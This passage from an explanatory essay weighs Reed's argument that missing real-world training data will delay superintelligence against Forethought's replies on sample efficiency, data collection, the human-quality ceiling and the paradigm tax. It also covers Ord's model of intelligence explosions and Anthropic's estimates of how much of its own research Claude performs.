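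Third, Reed argues that better sample efficiency can't help where there are no samples. This is true when a system starts a job, but it may not matter for long. A newly hired manager also has no data about her company's customers, and she learns as she works. An AI system that learned as fast as she does would need access to the job, but not a large dataset about it.

The fourth premise is that simulation can't supply the missing practice, partly because researchers in a data centre couldn't tell whether a system had improved. According to Reed, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a coding benchmark. His essay, *The Goodhart Singularity*, takes its title from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

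Researchers can make progress with an imperfect test, though less than its scores suggest. Suppose test scores and real skill follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.3. If researchers try 1,000 versions of a model and keep the one with the best score, that score will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and the version's real skill will on average be about 1 standard deviation above average (0.3 × 3.2). Progress would stop if repeated selection drove the correlation to zero, which is the danger Goodhart's law describes.

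Reed's other objection to simulation, which comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that people's wants become known only through their choices, so nobody can simulate how a market will respond to a new product. Reed compares this to Twilight Imperium, a strategy game that takes about 12 hours. He plans for weeks, and his plans fail within minutes because the other players don't do what he expected. The objection is a good reason to doubt detailed forecasts, but the best human entrepreneurs don't know their customers' future choices either, so an AI system could outperform them without being able to predict those choices.

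Reed concludes that general superintelligence will not arrive until companies deploy AI throughout the economy and collect data from its work. AI companies could instead recreate parts of the economy, for example by building factories and putting cameras on the workers, but he expects this to be slow and expensive too.

### Better learning instead of more data

Forethought replies that AI researchers would look for a learning algorithm that needs as few examples as a person does, rather than collect millions of examples of every job. Such learning is possible, since people already do it. The researchers could try new training methods, learning within a single conversation, synthetic data, or entirely new designs. Forethought is unsure whether training from scratch will ever match human sample efficiency, but it expects some combination of these approaches to work.

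Its forecast has three phases, and a shortage of data matters differently in each.

| Phase | What happens | Expected effect of a data shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | AI catches up with human AI researchers | Possibly a significant delay |
| Software intelligence explosion | AI rapidly improves AI software inside data centres | Slower steps, but still accelerating |
| Broad deployment | AI learns other jobs from real data | AI learns to automate most work in competitive industries within about a year |

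The first row is a large concession, because an intelligence explosion can't start until AI can do the research. AI can learn from plenty of computer code, but few records show how a good researcher decides which experiments are worth running. Reed told Transformer that he expects a delay here too, since much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice tasks for several frontier companies, and he says a shortage of experts limits the work. For instance, to build tasks that teach models to resist malicious instructions, the company needs people who are very good at attacking AI systems, and there aren't many of them.

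Forethought dates the start of the explosion from the point when a company would progress as fast with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. It guesses that the two together would then supply about ten times as much research labour as the humans alone. If about half of software progress depends on labour and the rest on compute, software would improve about three times as fast:

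10^0.5 ≈ 3.2

It puts the speed-up for AI progress as a whole at about two.

### The human-quality ceiling and the paradigm tax

Forethought accepts that an explosion would face two extra difficulties. The first comes from what it calls the human-quality ceiling, the quality of the best training data that developers can easily get from experts or from existing human work. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for training. Once AI is better than the experts, developers can no longer improve the data by hiring better ones, so the AI has to construct better examples itself, perhaps by spending a long time on each.

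In many fields, it should be possible to create training problems that their creators can't solve, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. Human experts already build practice tasks they couldn't complete themselves. Forethought also notes that training data has been approaching the ceiling in many areas, so if software progress there hasn't slowed, any slowdown from reaching the ceiling may be small.

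The second difficulty, the "paradigm tax", arises when AI invents new techniques. Today's models understand the Transformer design because they learned from millions of articles, tutorials and programs that explain or use it. A newly invented technique would have no such material. The AI could add a paper describing it to the next model's training data, but current models learn poorly from a few documents, so the AI would have to write a large and varied set of examples to teach the technique properly. It could also keep using familiar techniques, but then it would miss better ones. Forethought expects the tax to disappear once AI can learn a new idea from as few examples as a person needs.

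In Forethought's illustration, an intelligence explosion without these delays takes 4 months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and 1 more month to reach superintelligence. If both steps take 50 percent longer, they last 6 months and 1.5 months, and the total rises from 5 months to 7.5. The second step still takes a quarter as long as the first, so progress accelerates in both cases.

The result depends on the extra cost being the same at every step. Let q be the length of each step divided by the length of the one before, and suppose that the extra cost grows by a factor g from one step to the next. The ratio between steps is then

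g × q

Progress accelerates only if q multiplied by the factor by which the cost grows at each step is less than 1. In the illustration q is 1/4, so the cost would have to at least quadruple at each step to prevent acceleration. If q were 0.9, growth of about 11 percent per step would be enough.

Forethought treats the cost as constant because human data is equally absent at every step above the ceiling. That is plausible for mathematics and code, where a proof checker or a set of tests works however clever the author is. It is less convincing for research judgement, because people may not be able to tell whether a far better researcher has chosen the right question until the research is finished. If good examples became harder to check as AI improved, g would be greater than 1.

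Forethought would be surprised if the two factors together made the explosion take more than twice as long, though this is a judgement rather than a calculation. It also leaves out a more serious threat, which is that some improvements to algorithms work well only in larger training runs. Without those improvements, software progress might be half as fast. Forethought thinks this could well prevent an explosion, but counts it as a shortage of compute because hardware, by definition, grows slowly during an explosion.

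### Do learning algorithms transfer?

The reply to Reed depends on distinguishing a trained network from the procedure that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero procedure can train one network for chess and another for Go. Forethought therefore expects a learning algorithm developed on digital tasks to work on physical and social ones, even if a network trained on the digital tasks does not. It offers three main pieces of evidence.

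AlphaZero mastered several board games with one procedure, playing tens of millions of practice games. This is evidence that a procedure can transfer between similar problems when practice is almost unlimited, but in most jobs practice is scarce.

The Transformer spread much further, from text to images, sound and robot control, but its sample efficiency did not transfer as easily. When Google researchers applied it to image recognition in 2020, it did slightly worse than older networks after training on 1.3 million pictures and overtook them only with much larger datasets. Robots that use it still need new recordings of robot movements to train on.

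Human evolution is the best of the three cases because people really do learn from few examples. Evolution shaped this ability for survival on the savanna, yet people use it for string theory. But this transfer went from the physical and social world to abstract thought, whereas an algorithm developed in a data centre would have to transfer in the opposite direction. Moravec's paradox is a reason to expect that direction to be harder. Forethought answers that evolution had no goal of producing an algorithm that transfers, while AI companies could aim for one and measure their success.

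Researchers could develop an algorithm on mathematics and coding problems, then test it on the game World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software, government computer systems and a few real jobs. In digital tasks, unlike in much real work, a system can start again after a mistake, results arrive quickly, and the software records everything that happens. An algorithm could come to depend on these conditions, and more digital tests might never reveal this dependence.

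A small number of real tests would probably reveal whether a learning algorithm fails at some kinds of real job. If it failed at one in ten kinds, a trial on 20 kinds chosen at random would have an 88 percent chance of including at least one failure. Researchers in a data centre would therefore need only limited contact with the outside world to judge a learning algorithm, which weakens Reed's claim that they couldn't do so. Finding out why the algorithm failed and fixing it could take much longer.

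Both sides also cite driving. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo's cars needed far more practice, so it seems that algorithms could improve a lot. But the teenager has already spent 16 years learning how objects and people move. According to Transformer, the AI researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor blame the slow progress of self-driving cars partly on safety, which limits how quickly each version can learn on real roads. A better algorithm would need fewer rounds of learning, but each round would still have to be safe.

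### Four months of recordings

Even an excellent learner needs some examples of each job. Forethought suggests that 1,000 people in each occupation could record their screens and wear cameras for four months, which it says would produce 300 years of experience. The arithmetic is right:

1,000 people × 4 months = 4,000 months, or about 333 years

These working years, at 1,800 hours each, come to 600,000 hours, more than the half million hours Generalist says it has collected for all its robots. Covering 1,000 occupations would take a million people and 600 million hours. Paying each person an extra $10 an hour would cost $6 billion, which AI companies could afford. According to Transformer, they already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data.

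Even with this total, the recordings would have several gaps. An emergency that a worker meets once in a 40-year career would appear about eight times. One that happens once in 1,000 working years, such as an unusual failure in a power station, would have only a 28 percent chance of appearing at all, and it could be the one that matters most. Simulation or old accident reports might fill some of these gaps.

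Recording more people can't make up for a recording period of only four months. Four months of an architect's work won't show whether the building leaks five years later. Recordings from May to August would also miss the busiest season for many tax accountants. Past records could connect some decisions with their results, but they rarely show how people made those decisions. Recordings of experts also contain few beginners' mistakes, so a system would still need practice of its own.

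Some skills are specific to one role in one company, and Forethought accepts that AI would have to learn these more slowly, by following the person who does the job. Reed expects that even if everyone at TSMC, the Taiwanese chip maker, wore a camera and explained their work, the first attempt to train on the recordings would fail and repeated attempts would add years. Jobs may also change as AI takes over parts of them, which would make older recordings less useful.

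Companies may refuse to share their data, since an AI trained on it could help their competitors. Forethought gives the example of a sandwich industry made up of three companies that each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry's profits rise to $9, or $3 each if they split them equally. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third company controls the one missing piece and takes $4 of that. Each company would therefore prefer to be the one that holds out, so the deal that benefits all of them may never happen.

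Forethought still expects most companies in competitive industries to take part. The AI company could pay them in shares, or train a separate system for each company that works only there. Separate systems would learn more slowly because each would have less data. Forethought's estimate of about a year doesn't fit hospitals, courts and government offices well, because they have fewer competitors.

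Forethought and Reed both expect a system to get the data it needs for most jobs through contact with the economy. Forethought expects this to take months because the system will already learn as well as a person, while Reed expects it to take years because he doubts that anyone can develop such a system before that contact begins.

### The shape of an explosion

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists missing training data as one of several ceilings at which an intelligence explosion could level off. The data he means is information that depends on context or is hard to put into words. A system could be very intelligent and still lack certain skills because nobody had the data to train those skills. He also warns that compute efficiency could rise enormously without making a system better at work that no program can score.

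His main subject is the generation time, the time it takes for an improved system to produce the next improvement. Economists often model explosive growth with the equation

dA/dt = k × A^r

where A is the system's ability, k is a constant, and r determines whether growth accelerates. If r is greater than 1, A becomes infinite at a definite date. Ord shows that this can't happen if improvements come in separate rounds and each round takes at least some minimum time, because a finite number of finite improvements can't add up to infinity. Growth can still be extremely fast.

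In a classic example from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. Working twice as fast, they achieve the next doubling in one year, the next in six months, and so on, so computer speed becomes infinite after four years. If each doubling took some minimum time, the speed would remain finite.

If each round needs at least four months to collect data from the real world, the first three doublings still take 3.5 years, but every later one takes four months. After four years, the researchers have completed four doublings and are 16 times as fast as at the start. From then on, their speed increases eightfold every year. A fixed wait for data would therefore rule out infinite growth, which nobody expects, but would still allow very rapid progress. A wait that grew longer as tasks became more ambitious would be a greater obstacle.

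### How much AI research is automated

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its own research AI does (*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*). It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where people do everything, to AL5, where AI works entirely on its own. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic's model Claude worked at that level on 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, or higher. None of the work had reached AL5.

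To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and messages and sorted them into 542 categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. Using Claude to judge Claude's work could bias the result, and nobody outside the company has published a check of it.

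In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary calls the figure the clearest indication yet that AI can speed up the development of future models. But the index measures how much of the work AI leads, not how fast the research advances. If people still have to decide what to try and whether it worked, AI could lead much more of the work without producing better models much sooner.

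A later study of work at Anthropic suggests that people do hold the agents back. In March 2026, agents worked more hours than employees for the first time, but they spend about 80 percent of each session waiting for human input (Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*). At that rate, even an infinitely fast agent would finish a session only 1.25 times sooner (1/0.8). Employees can run many sessions at once, so the waiting limits total output less than it limits the speed of each session. Engineers now submit about five times as many code changes as they did six months earlier, but the study cautions that more code isn't necessarily better code (NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*).

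Measuring the speed-up directly is hard. The testing organisation METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and doubted that staff surveys give reliable estimates (METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). It also noted that AI could accelerate research substantially before automating all of it, so the absence of AL5 work is weak evidence that progress remains at its old pace. Extrapolating the rise from 1 to 26 percent would be just as unsafe, because Ord shows that we can't tell from growth over a limited period whether a process will later explode.

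Even complete automation of AI research would not refute Reed's argument, because he accepts that AI companies have practical experience in this field. They write code every day, use their own products and can see what works. A better test would be whether a model could quickly learn a job for which its developers had almost no records, such as running a factory or negotiating a contract, and then do it as well as an experienced person.
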